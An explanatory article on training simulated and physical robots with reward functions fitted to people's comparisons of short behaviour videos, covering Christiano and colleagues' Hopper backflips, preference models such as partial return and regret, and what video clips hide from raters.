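# Learning reward functions from human comparisons of robot behaviour videos

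## Why compare videos, and how the training loop works

Learning a reward function from comparisons makes it possible to train a robot when nobody has written its goal down as a formula. People watch pairs of short videos of the robot and say which shows better behaviour. A program fits a scoring function to their choices, and the robot practises until its behaviour scores well. Most experiments so far have used simulated robots. Companies also use this method, with written answers in place of videos, as part of training large language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

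Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated robot that consists of a single jointed leg. Hopper comes with a formula that rewards its usual task, hopping forward. The researchers saw no clear way to write such a formula for a backflip, but they could recognise a backflip when they saw one. They compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, choosing the better clip in each pair, and Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. With 800 comparisons, they taught Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to move forward on one leg. Because the researchers both chose the clips that trained Hopper and judged the result, the backflip is limited as evidence.

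### Policies, rewards and trial and error

Hopper's policy, the rule that determines its actions, is a neural network. Many times a second, it takes in an observation (the positions and speeds of the leg's parts) and outputs an action (how hard to turn each joint). A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions from one stretch of behaviour.

A reward function gives each moment of a trajectory a number, and reinforcement learning is the trial and error that makes those numbers large in total. The robot acts, the learning algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action, and it changes the network so that actions with better consequences become more likely. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the total to maximise is

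r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number just below 1. For their simulated robots Christiano and colleagues set γ to 0.995, which means that a reward 200 steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now.

None of this depends on where the rewards come from. Standard benchmark tasks, unlike the backflip, have a reward function that an engineer wrote by hand, called the true reward. Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from the robot and instead trained it on a learned reward, a function that a program fits to people's comparisons.

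### Why reward functions are hard to write

A reward for hopping forward is easy to write because a simulator provides forward speed directly. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as harder cases. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor measures whether a table is clean. An engineer can write a simpler reward that roughly tracks the goal, but reinforcement learning will then find behaviour that scores well on that approximation, and this behaviour is often not what the engineer wanted.

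This happens on physical robots too. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a Franka arm, a common research robot, set a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup. Policies that learned from success or failure alone put the items in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down. Adding a reward term for carefulness might fix that, but someone would have to define carefulness in terms of camera images and decide how to weigh it against speed. The comfort of people nearby, who may not want a knife pointed at them, would need another term. Rewarding only success also gives the robot very little to learn from at first on a long task like this one, because perfect runs are so rare.

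### Why comparisons and not demonstrations or scores

If someone can show the robot what to do, there may be no need to write a reward. The robot can copy the recorded actions, which is called imitation learning, or a program can work out a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But a person can't show a one-legged robot how to backflip by doing a backflip themselves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about robots with many joints and non-human bodies in general. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) adds that people find aggressive driving manoeuvres hard to demonstrate.

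Learning from a good demonstration, where one exists, is faster than learning from comparisons. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) tested both approaches on two small simulated problems, with a program in place of the human judge. Inverse reinforcement learning, which began with an expert's trajectory, found the best policy in the second round on a model of cancer treatment. It needed seven rounds on average on the "mountain car", an underpowered car that must rock its way out of a valley. Learning from comparisons took about 15 rounds to match it on each problem. The extra rounds are a reasonable trade for not needing an expert's trajectory, at least on problems this small.

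Numerical scores wouldn't require a demonstrator either. A rater could watch one clip and give it 7 out of 10, but it is hard to decide what a 7 means and to apply the same standard an hour later. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on robot tasks, though they report this from experience and give no measurements.

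The researchers also tested whether a program learns better from comparisons or from scores. They replaced people with a simulated rater that answered from the true reward. In some runs it named the clip with the higher total reward. In others it gave the exact total for each clip, and the researchers fitted the learned reward to those numbers. On the simulated robots, with 700 labels per run, comparisons worked much better. This is surprising, because the exact totals contain all the information in the comparisons and more. The researchers suggest that rewards vary so much in size that the totals are hard to fit, whereas predicting which clip has the higher total is a smoother problem. On Atari video games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of answer was consistently better. The test is a good reason to train on comparisons, but it provides no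 evidence about human consistency because no humans took part.

People can also give usable scores for some tasks. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes a technique of Cabi and colleagues called reward sketching. A person draws a curve between 0 and 1 along the timeline of a robot video to show how far the task has progressed at each moment. A model trained on a small set of these curves then scores a much larger collection of videos. Progress towards a known end state is easy to draw this way, but it is less obvious what curve to draw for a clumsy backflip.

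### The loop

However people give their judgements, they cannot judge everything. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for anyone to watch. The learned reward is the way around this. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the behaviour, and the learned reward scored all of it. For a simulated robot the procedure goes like this:

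1. The policy acts, and the program records the trajectories. At the start the network's weights are random, so the behaviour is too.
2. The program cuts clips of 1.5 seconds out of the trajectories and pairs them up. It draws about ten times as many pairs as it will show, and keeps the ones on which three separately fitted versions of the learned reward disagree most.
3. A rater watches both clips and presses a key for the left one, the right one, a tie or "can't tell". Each such request is a query and the recorded answer is a label. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over the average query. The program stores a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards the "can't tell" answers.
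4. The program refits the learned reward, itself a small neural network, so that the clips people preferred tend to get higher totals. The formula for this comes from the statistics of paired comparisons.
5. The learning algorithm scores the policy's latest behaviour with the new version of the learned reward and adjusts the policy to score higher. The adjusted policy produces new trajectories, and new clips come from those.

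In practice, these steps run at the same time. The robot keeps practising on the latest version of the learned reward while the rater works through clips from slightly earlier, and each refit takes effect when it is ready. The reward therefore changes while the policy is still learning from it. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that tolerate changing rewards, rescaled the learned reward to keep its spread constant, and gave the policy a small bonus for varied actions so that it would keep exploring.

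Queries are most frequent at the start of training. A quarter of them show the untrained policy, and the rate then falls to half its starting value after two million frames. It never drops to zero, because an improving policy gets into situations that the early clips did not show, where the learned reward is little better than a guess. The researchers tested this by having a simulated rater answer all the queries at the start. The learned reward then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, the trained player sometimes avoided losing points but never scored, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

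In several standard robot benchmarks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. This is an easily missed source of help, because the learner can pick up that falling matters before any rater has said so. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings so that the raters' answers were the robot's only guidance about what to do.

### From 2011 to 2026

The basic loop predates the backflip experiment. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag proposed a version of it in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) for swarms of small robots, where people know what they want the swarm to do but not what each robot should do to achieve it. The robot demonstrates a policy from start to finish, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a program learns from the rankings to estimate how good a policy is. The robot then uses this estimate to choose which candidate policy to demonstrate next. To describe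 a demonstration, the researchers grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and recorded the share of time it spent in each, so they did not have to design features of the task by hand. They tested the method in simulation, with a program as the expert. In a maze, the robot reached its target after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when it had no learned estimate and the expert had to judge every candidate.

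The 2012 method of Akrour and colleagues added a better way to pick the next demonstration. Many different estimates can fit the same few rankings. For each new candidate, the program approximates how good the best demonstration would be, on average over those estimates, once the expert has compared the candidate with the current favourite. It then shows the expert the candidate with the highest value. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on the mountain car and the cancer model.

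Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli reduced how much the expert has to watch, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Each of their queries showed two short snippets that began in the same state. The snippets lasted 10 or 20 time steps on three simulated tasks and 300 on a fourth, riding a bicycle, where 300 steps took a few seconds. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever snippet looks more like it. They estimated that policy directly, using hand-picked features, rather than fitting a reward function. An automated expert answered the queries. On the mountain car task, 50 selected queries did as well as more than 500 random ones, but selection made little difference on two of the four tasks.

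Sadigh and colleagues wrote a program that constructs its queries from scratch. Each query is a pair of trajectories that obey the vehicle's physics, designed so that the answer will eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. In simulated driving, this method reached the desired reward function faster than methods without active selection or without constructed queries. They then ran a study with human raters.

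Short clips and selected queries both existed before the backflip, and Christiano and colleagues mainly added scale. They used deep networks for the policy and the learned reward, which let them train robots with dozens of degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) without hand-made features. Their clips could begin in different situations, so they did not need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. For most of the benchmark robots, the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Short clips also made each comparison faster, so Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues with less than ten times the human time.

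In 2026 roboticists still use comparisons, but often with less human labour for each one. Wan and colleagues describe human verdicts as the labels closest to the intended task, but also as costly and sparse, which is why researchers use them to train cheaper judges. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, generate comparisons without human raters by ranking an expert's run above a failed one, and a video that runs forward above the same video with a stretch rewound. They trained a general-purpose reward model partly on such pairs, from a collection of over a million trajectories. On a physical arm, it raised a pretrained policy's success rate on one task from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes. Torne and colleagues still used human raters, but had them compare full trajectories of the physical Franka arm along axes they could name themselves, such as speed or hygiene, because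 "which is better overall?" often had no clear answer. One run might move a slice of toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula and drops the toast. Across four tasks the method beat the next-best one by 38 percentage points. Its training loop is also slower than Hopper's, since a physical robot cannot practise for thousands of hours. The arm collects a batch of runs, people label pairs of them, and the policy trains on the stored data before the arm moves again.

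## Turning comparisons into a reward function

A label compares two whole clips, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every moment of behaviour. The fourth step of the loop therefore needs a preference model, an assumed formula that links the rewards in two clips to the probability that a rater picks each one. Most researchers use the same formula but disagree about whether it describes how people judge videos, and the answer affects what the robot learns.

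### The standard fit

Christiano and colleagues start by adding up the learned reward over each clip. If r̂ is the learned reward and a clip has k steps, the total is

R = r̂(o₁, a₁) + r̂(o₂, a₂) + … + r̂(oₖ, aₖ)

where oₜ and aₜ are the observation and the action at step t. This total is the clip's partial return, "partial" because the clip covers only part of a trajectory. The difference between two totals then goes through a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

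P(rater prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Two clips with equal totals get a probability of 0.5 each. If the totals are 2 and 1, the first clip gets 0.73. A gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other. The formula has no discount factor, so it treats raters as indifferent to when something good happens in the clip.

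The program then looks for a reward function whose predictions match the labels. For each label it computes a loss, −ln of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's answer. In the example with totals of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first clip and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. The sum over all labels is the cross-entropy loss, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Surprising answers have more influence than expected ones. In the example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the totals has a size of 0.27 for the expected answer, which widens the difference, and 0.73 for the surprising answer, which narrows it.

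The labels don't show which moment of a clip the rater liked, so the network has to learn this from many clips. If raters keep preferring clips in which Hopper is upside down in mid-air, whatever else those clips contain, the network gradually learns to give those moments a higher reward.

With half a vote for each clip, a tie has a loss of −½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P). This is lowest when P is 0.5, so training on a tie moves the two totals closer together. For totals of 2 and 1 the loss is 0.81, and it falls to 0.69 when the totals are equal. A "can't tell" answer means that the rater could not judge the clips, not that they were equally good, so discarding it avoids this effect.

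### Mistakes, small samples and arbitrary scales

Under the plain formula, a rater almost never picks a much worse clip. But real raters sometimes press the wrong key or look away, even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. This changes the probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05, which lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71.

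With this small change, one mistaken label does little damage to a reward function that many other labels support. Suppose the totals differ by 5 and the rater picks the video with the lower total. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of 0.007, so the loss is about 5.0. With the 10 percent assumption, the probability is 0.056 and the loss is about 2.9, and the loss can never exceed 3.0, however large the gap. The gradient pushing the totals back together also falls from 0.99 to 0.11.

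A neural network can also memorise a few hundred labels, so Christiano and colleagues took several precautions. They trained three networks to predict the reward, each on its own random sample of the labels, in which some labels appeared more than once and others not at all. They held back about 37 percent of each network's data for checking, and the program penalised large weights just enough to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The learned reward is the average of the three networks' outputs. Where the labels provide little information, the networks tend to make different errors, and averaging cancels some of them.

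Before averaging the networks' outputs, the program puts them on a common scale so that the network with the largest outputs does not dominate the average. This is necessary because the labels do not determine a useful scale. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predictions. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes raters look more consistent, which changes the predictions but not which policy is best.

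The learning algorithm needs a stable scale too, because the bonus for varied actions would count for half as much if the learned reward doubled in size after a refit. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues gave the rewards a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Setting the mean to zero fixes the additive constant, which the labels don't determine and which matters a lot for some tasks.

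### What do people compare?

The standard formula assumes that raters consider only the rewards collected during the clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge this way. They give the example of two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts somewhere safe and heads for the wall, but the clip ends just before it crashes. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before any penalty, although most people would presumably choose the second.

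Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the largest total reward that the robot could still collect from a given situation if it acted perfectly from then on. The bracket contains what the robot collected plus the best it can still hope for. To put invented numbers on the car, let a scrape cost 1 and a crash cost 100. The first car starts at a value of 0 and ends at −100, with a partial return of 0, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts at −1, because a scrape is the best it can manage, and ends at 0 with a partial return of −1. Its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The probability of choosing clip 1 follows the same logistic curve as before, with regret₂ − regret₁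 in place of R₁ − R₂.

When chance plays a part, the formula works step by step:

regret = sum over steps of [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, and Q\* is the total reward to expect after taking action aₜ there and acting perfectly afterwards. This version of regret depends on decisions and not on luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. The difference Q\* − V\* is called the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other, so a clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages.

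The two formulas also disagree on tasks more ordinary than the car example. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the standard formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. But the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4. The formulas disagree in the same way in any task where the reward stays constant until the end, including chess and football.

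Regret also has a weakness, because it requires a rater who knows what perfect behaviour would be. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. One clip shows a short move to the left edge, and the other shows a longer move that makes real progress. The person picks the first clip because they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot out on the right, near the treasure. A program that fits regret and uses the true layout can only fit this choice by placing a large reward at the left edge, where the person wanted nothing.

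Marklund and Van Roy instead use the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus V(end), the rater's possibly mistaken estimate of what will follow. The program fits the reward function and V at the same time, so the rater's mistaken belief about the left edge affects V but not the reward function. They prove that, under two assumptions about how people's choices between clips relate to what they want in the long run, if a reward function and a V together explain the choices, that reward function is correct. The theorem applies to idealised raters and to behaviour that goes on for ever.

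Bootstrapped return and regret rank the car clips the same way, but they differ in how much the starting point affects them. If one robot recovers perfectly from a stumble and another walks comfortably but wastes a step, the first has zero regret because every decision was right. The second may still have the higher bootstrapped return because it ends in a better position. Only data from people can show whether raters favour good decisions or good situations.

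Marklund and Van Roy point to one sign, in the backflip paper, that raters look ahead. Christiano and colleagues had suggested that their learned reward gives positive values to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. This is weak evidence about people, because the suggestion was meant to explain runs with 1,400 labels from a simulated rater that answered strictly by partial return.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

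Adding a constant c to every reward raises the partial return of a clip with k steps by c × k. If two clips have the same length, the difference between their partial returns stays the same. A program that fits partial returns therefore cannot determine c from comparisons of such clips, however many people answer.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if the robot always practises for a fixed time, because every trajectory gains the same amount, but it matters when episodes vary in length. For example, if a robot loses 1 point per step on its way to a goal, a 5-step route scores −5 and a 10-step route scores −10, so the shorter route is better. Adding 2 to every reward changes the scores to 5 and 10. The longer route is now better, and the best policy never reaches the goal, even though both reward functions predict the same answers to every query.

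Knox and colleagues treat this as a failure of identifiability. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited answers to every possible query would be enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it was optimal, so the top-ranked clips show the best actions in every situation. Adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are best, and when it does, the answers change too.

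Partial return also fails when raters never make mistakes. Suppose a robot can choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins some amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. A perfectly consistent rater ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. The ranking is the same whether the prize is 11, which makes the gamble worth taking, or 9, which does not. When raters are inconsistent, how often they give each answer shows how large the gaps in value are. The standard method therefore depends on people being inconsistent in exactly the way the logistic curve describes.

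One way around the missing constant is to remove early endings, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that all episodes have the same length. Another, used by Knox and colleagues, is to fix the reward at 0 for all time after an episode ends and include some clips that end early. They call this imperfect because people may not see the time after a task as worth nothing. A robot that finishes early might be free to do something else useful.

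### What the human data show

To test the formulas on people, Knox and colleagues built a game with a known true reward. A delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 map. A move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, while a coin adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the episode. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, learned these amounts from instructions and practice rounds. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long. Of 143 participants, the researchers dropped 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep. The other 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

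The researchers knew the true reward, so they could compute each clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the answers better. The table gives the average loss on answers they left out of the fit.

| Preference model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Partial return and the values of the start and end, weighted freely | 0.55 |

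Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well. Partial return's loss of 0.62 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of roughly 54 percent, and regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to roughly 56 percent.

The formula in the last row of the table contains the same three quantities as regret, but the researchers fitted the weights to the data. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the value of the end situation got a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start got −0.53. Under regret these weights would be 1 and −1, and under partial return alone they would both be 0. People clearly looked ahead, since they cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it made on the way. But they adjusted for the starting situation only about half as much as regret requires. Bootstrapped return doesn't adjust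 for it at all, so these participants fall about midway between regret and bootstrapped return, assuming they could tell roughly how good each position was.

The same data provide a test of the 10 percent assumption. Knox and colleagues added a share of random answers to each formula and let the program fit the size of that share, but the losses did not improve. This is weak evidence about ordinary raters, because the researchers had already removed the people most likely to answer carelessly.

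The researchers then fitted reward functions to the answers and computed the best policy for each. On their scale, a van that moves at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. With the 1,437 preferences from the first stage of data collection, the policy from the regret model scored 0.999 and the policy from the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random.

Partial return did so badly here mainly because of the missing constant. In the first stage, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so the answers gave no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. The researchers had noticed the problem and collected a second stage that included clips with early endings. With all the data, both fits gave near-perfect policies. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, partial return fell back to −12.7. The result is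 a strong warning about tasks that can end at different times, but much weaker evidence about what people compare.

Smaller samples of the full dataset allow a fairer comparison. With about 18 to 90 preferences per fit, fitting regret produced near-perfect policies more often than fitting partial return. Simulated raters gave similar results on 100 randomly generated maps when the labels exactly followed the formula being fitted. With 30 labels, only regret succeeded on 17 maps, only partial return on 7, and both on 66. When the researchers swapped the labels, fitting partial return to regret-based answers worked better than fitting regret to answers based on partial return. Partial return, the standard formula, may therefore be the safer choice when nobody knows how the raters judge.

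Judging a video of a robot is very different from judging this game. The participants saw a complete map, had learned the reward or penalty for everything on it, and compared sequences of only three moves. Someone watching Hopper for a second and a half hasn't been taught what is rewarded, and may have no idea what the leg could have done better. The finding that people look ahead probably still applies, since anyone can see that a falling robot is in trouble, but the exact weights probably don't. The method would also be hard to transfer, because computing regret means working out the best possible behaviour again each time the reward function changes. Knox and colleagues approximated this for a reward function with only six parts.

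### Why the standard fit works anyway

If people look ahead and the standard formula assumes they don't, it is surprising that Hopper learned anything. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both formulas add up a number over the steps of each clip and pass the difference between the two totals through a logistic curve. The program fits that number to the raters' answers, whatever it represents. If the raters judge by regret, the number that best fits their answers is the optimal advantage, and the program uses it as a reward.

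This mistake is mostly harmless. The best action in any situation has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so a robot that maximises total advantage chooses the same actions as one that maximises the original reward. It may even learn faster, because the advantage gives it feedback on every action, whereas an ordinary reward for reaching a goal arrives only at the end. In principle, the robot could skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest learned advantage.

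A fitted advantage will not be exactly zero for the best action everywhere, and even small errors can be dangerous when a robot treats it as a reward. If the advantage is slightly positive around a loop, a path that returns to where it began, the robot can keep gaining reward by repeating the loop forever. Knox and colleagues studied this looping in grid worlds with simulated raters. This is another reason to take care with tasks that end when the robot succeeds.

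### Changing the formula or skipping the reward

Several later methods keep the logistic curve and change what goes into it. The first problem they address is memory. A standard learned reward sees one moment at a time, but a double backflip depends on how many times the robot has already turned over, and no single moment shows this. People may also give extra weight to one striking event and ignore the rest of the clip. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum with

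w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + wₖr̂ₖ

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, produces each reward r̂ₜ from the clip up to step t and each weight wₜ from the whole clip. After fitting, the robot trains on the rewards alone, which are computed from a window of its recent history. The weights only help to explain the raters' answers. In a maze, they peaked when, for example, the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

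The researchers answered between 100 and 1,000 queries per task themselves and trained simulated robots only on stored recordings. The gains varied widely by task. For a four-legged robot crossing mazes, the new method averaged 49, compared with 20 for a standard learned reward and 59 for the true reward. A network with memory but no importance weights scored 24, so memory alone was not enough to match the new method. On tasks where a robot arm lifts or moves objects, the new method scored 75 and the standard one 73. In a separate demonstration, Hopper learned double backflips from 300 queries, but failed to learn them with a reward calculated from one moment at a time.

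Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, accept the regret formula and avoid the cost of computing regret. They use a result from a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. In that version, the optimal advantage of an action equals α log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in situation s, and α is a constant that sets how much variety counts. They put this expression in place of the advantage, so the score of a clip becomes

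sum over steps of γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The program adjusts the policy directly, without a reward function or reinforcement learning, until the actions in preferred clips are more probable than those in rejected ones. The missing constant is no longer a problem, because the probabilities of all actions in a situation must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise at once.

Hejna and colleagues tested this on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, using stored recordings and a simulated rater that compared clips by regret. When each clip appeared in one comparison and the policy received numerical measurements, their method did better on five of the six tasks than one that fits a reward first. When the policy received camera images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks, but theirs trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the other. The tests somewhat favour their method because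 the simulated rater followed the formula that the method assumes.

Hejna and colleagues also tested the method on human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected for simulated walking and hopping, with mixed results. It scored 109 against Preference Transformer's 87 on one set of Hopper recordings, but 48 against 77 on one set for a two-legged walker. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker labels fit regret poorly because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. If so, a labeller's habits can affect the results more than the choice of algorithm does.

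*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness, which is that a label constrains only the total reward over a clip. A clip with a total of 5 might have earned 1 at each of five steps, or 5 at the first step and nothing afterwards, and the label fits both equally well. Yet most methods then use the fitted function to evaluate single steps, which the labels don't directly constrain.

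PAWS uses the regret formula to fit an advantage function to whole clips, and then applies the function only to whole clips. The policy learns to imitate the recorded clips, and every action in a clip gets the same weight, proportional to e^(A/λ), where A is the clip's total advantage. The policy copies only the few best clips when λ is small and copies all of them almost equally when λ is large. The program sets λ so that a chosen share of the clips, 10 percent on the arm tasks, gets most of the weight.

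On ten simulated arm tasks with 500 simulated preferences, PAWS succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for Preference Transformer, 68 percent for contrastive preference learning, and 57 percent for plain imitation of all the recordings. With 50 preferences, PAWS barely led Preference Transformer, at about 51 percent to 50. In another experiment, the researchers kept the advantage function and changed only how the policy used it, weighting single steps instead of whole clips. Success with 500 preferences fell from 78 percent to 67 or 63 percent, depending on the type of network. The ambiguity within clips therefore lowers success, at least on this kind of data.

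Taranovic and colleagues also had ten people outside the research team compare 50 pairs of clips on each of two robot-arm tasks, and trained one policy per person. The better version of PAWS succeeded at opening a door 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for Preference Transformer. The success rates for pressing a button were 57 and 55 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

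The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Giving every step the same weight suits such data. The researchers acknowledge that equal weighting would work much less well for a clip with one brilliant move and one blunder. The tests of both PAWS and contrastive preference learning also used a fixed set of recordings. Hopper learned its first backflips by practising on a learned reward between rounds of comparisons, and neither method has yet been shown to take a robot that far beyond its recordings.

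## What the video shows the rater and what it hides

The rater sees a video of the robot, usually from one side and often lasting less than two seconds, while the program that fits the learned reward uses the joint angles, speeds and motor commands at every time step. If something matters to the task but doesn't appear in the video, the labels contain no direct information about it. Raters also give good labels to bad behaviour that looks good from the camera's angle.

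### From trajectory to video

A simulator tracks the position of every part of the robot, and graphics software draws the robot as seen from a virtual camera. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, each 1.5-second clip covered 15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task. Contractors saw two clips side by side and answered with the arrow keys.

The camera position affects the labels. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the cart could slide out of the picture. The researchers warned contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers for this reason, and asked them to prefer a visible, upright pole to one that was off screen. That preference relies on a sensible guess about what the robot is doing off screen, but it also raises the learned reward for staying in view.

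### How long a clip should be

A still frame is quick to look at, but it leaves out motion. A picture of the Hopper robot upside down could come from a backflip or a fall. Stills also give the program less to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested this with 700 labels per run from a simulated rater, so difficulty interpreting stills could not have affected the labels. Single frames gave very different results from clips and would have needed significantly more comparisons to match them.

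The researchers also found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. A label on a longer clip covers more moments, but the program then has to divide the credit among them. Very short clips wasted people's time because raters needed a while just to understand the situation, however short the clip was. The time per query grew roughly in line with clip length only once clips passed a certain length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which this held, and settled on 1.5 seconds for robots.

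Suppose, for illustration, that raters need four seconds to compare a pair of clips up to 1.5 seconds long, and proportionally more for longer ones. Cutting the clips to half a second saves no time and removes two-thirds of the frames. Lengthening them to three seconds doubles the rating time to eight seconds, in which the rater could have compared two pairs of 1.5-second clips. Those two comparisons would have been more informative, because long clips give less information per frame. The researchers published no timings for different lengths, so anyone with a slower robot would have to find the right length again.

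The 1.7-second clips may have been too short for the video game Qbert, in which the player has to change the colour of blocks without running into enemies or jumping off the side. A player trained on 5,500 human labels failed to beat the first level, while one trained with a simulated rater eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate. The contrast fits that explanation, since a simulated rater uses the true rewards instead of watching the clips. But the human result comes from a single run, and the contractors worked at uneven rates and may have disagreed with one another.

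Some tasks are hard to judge from a 1.5-second clip. To tell whether an arm has put a can in the right place safely and without detours, a rater needs to see the whole run. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) showed people complete runs, each up to about eight seconds long, of a simulated arm moving a can from one table to another. With an ordinary two-video display, people took about 12 seconds per query, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for the short clips of Christiano and colleagues.

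Raters can also judge finished policies. In the *ICPL* trials (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a volunteer watched six videos after training was complete and chose the best and worst. A language model then used the choices to write new reward functions. This format suits qualities that only a complete movement shows. When the task was to make a simulated humanoid jump like a person, a volunteer passed over videos in which it got off the ground by lifting one leg first. The volunteer picked one in which it seemed to try to jump with both legs but never left the ground, and in later policies this became a human-like jump. The drawback is that each new set of videos required several hours of training, and an experiment took two or three days.

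### Quantities a camera does not record

The usual benchmark rewards for simulated robots subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters cannot see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties from the true reward. This made the test fair to the raters, but it also means the results give no evidence about teaching a robot to move efficiently. The learned reward received the robot's actions as input, so it could have included a penalty for large torques. But the program could learn such a penalty from the labels only where high torque coincided with visible jerking.

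Before designing their labelling system, Lyu and colleagues asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos of the can-moving arm and then to talk through recordings of their own sessions. All 12 named either safety or efficiency as their top priority. The videos don't show contact force, which is part of safety, or power use, which is part of efficiency. Participants said they would consider both if they had the information.

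The raters also missed or misread things that were visible. One did not notice a can bump against the table. Another at first treated knocking a can over as a serious failure because he thought the arm couldn't pick it up. He changed his mind when he saw the arm push a can down and grab it. If he had already marked clips down for this, those labels followed a rule he no longer believed in.

Some tasks depend on information that isn't in the scene. Anymal, a simulated robot dog, has to follow random movement commands. A viewer may see it walking left but can't tell from the picture alone whether that was the command. Yu and colleagues therefore excluded Anymal from their trials with people.

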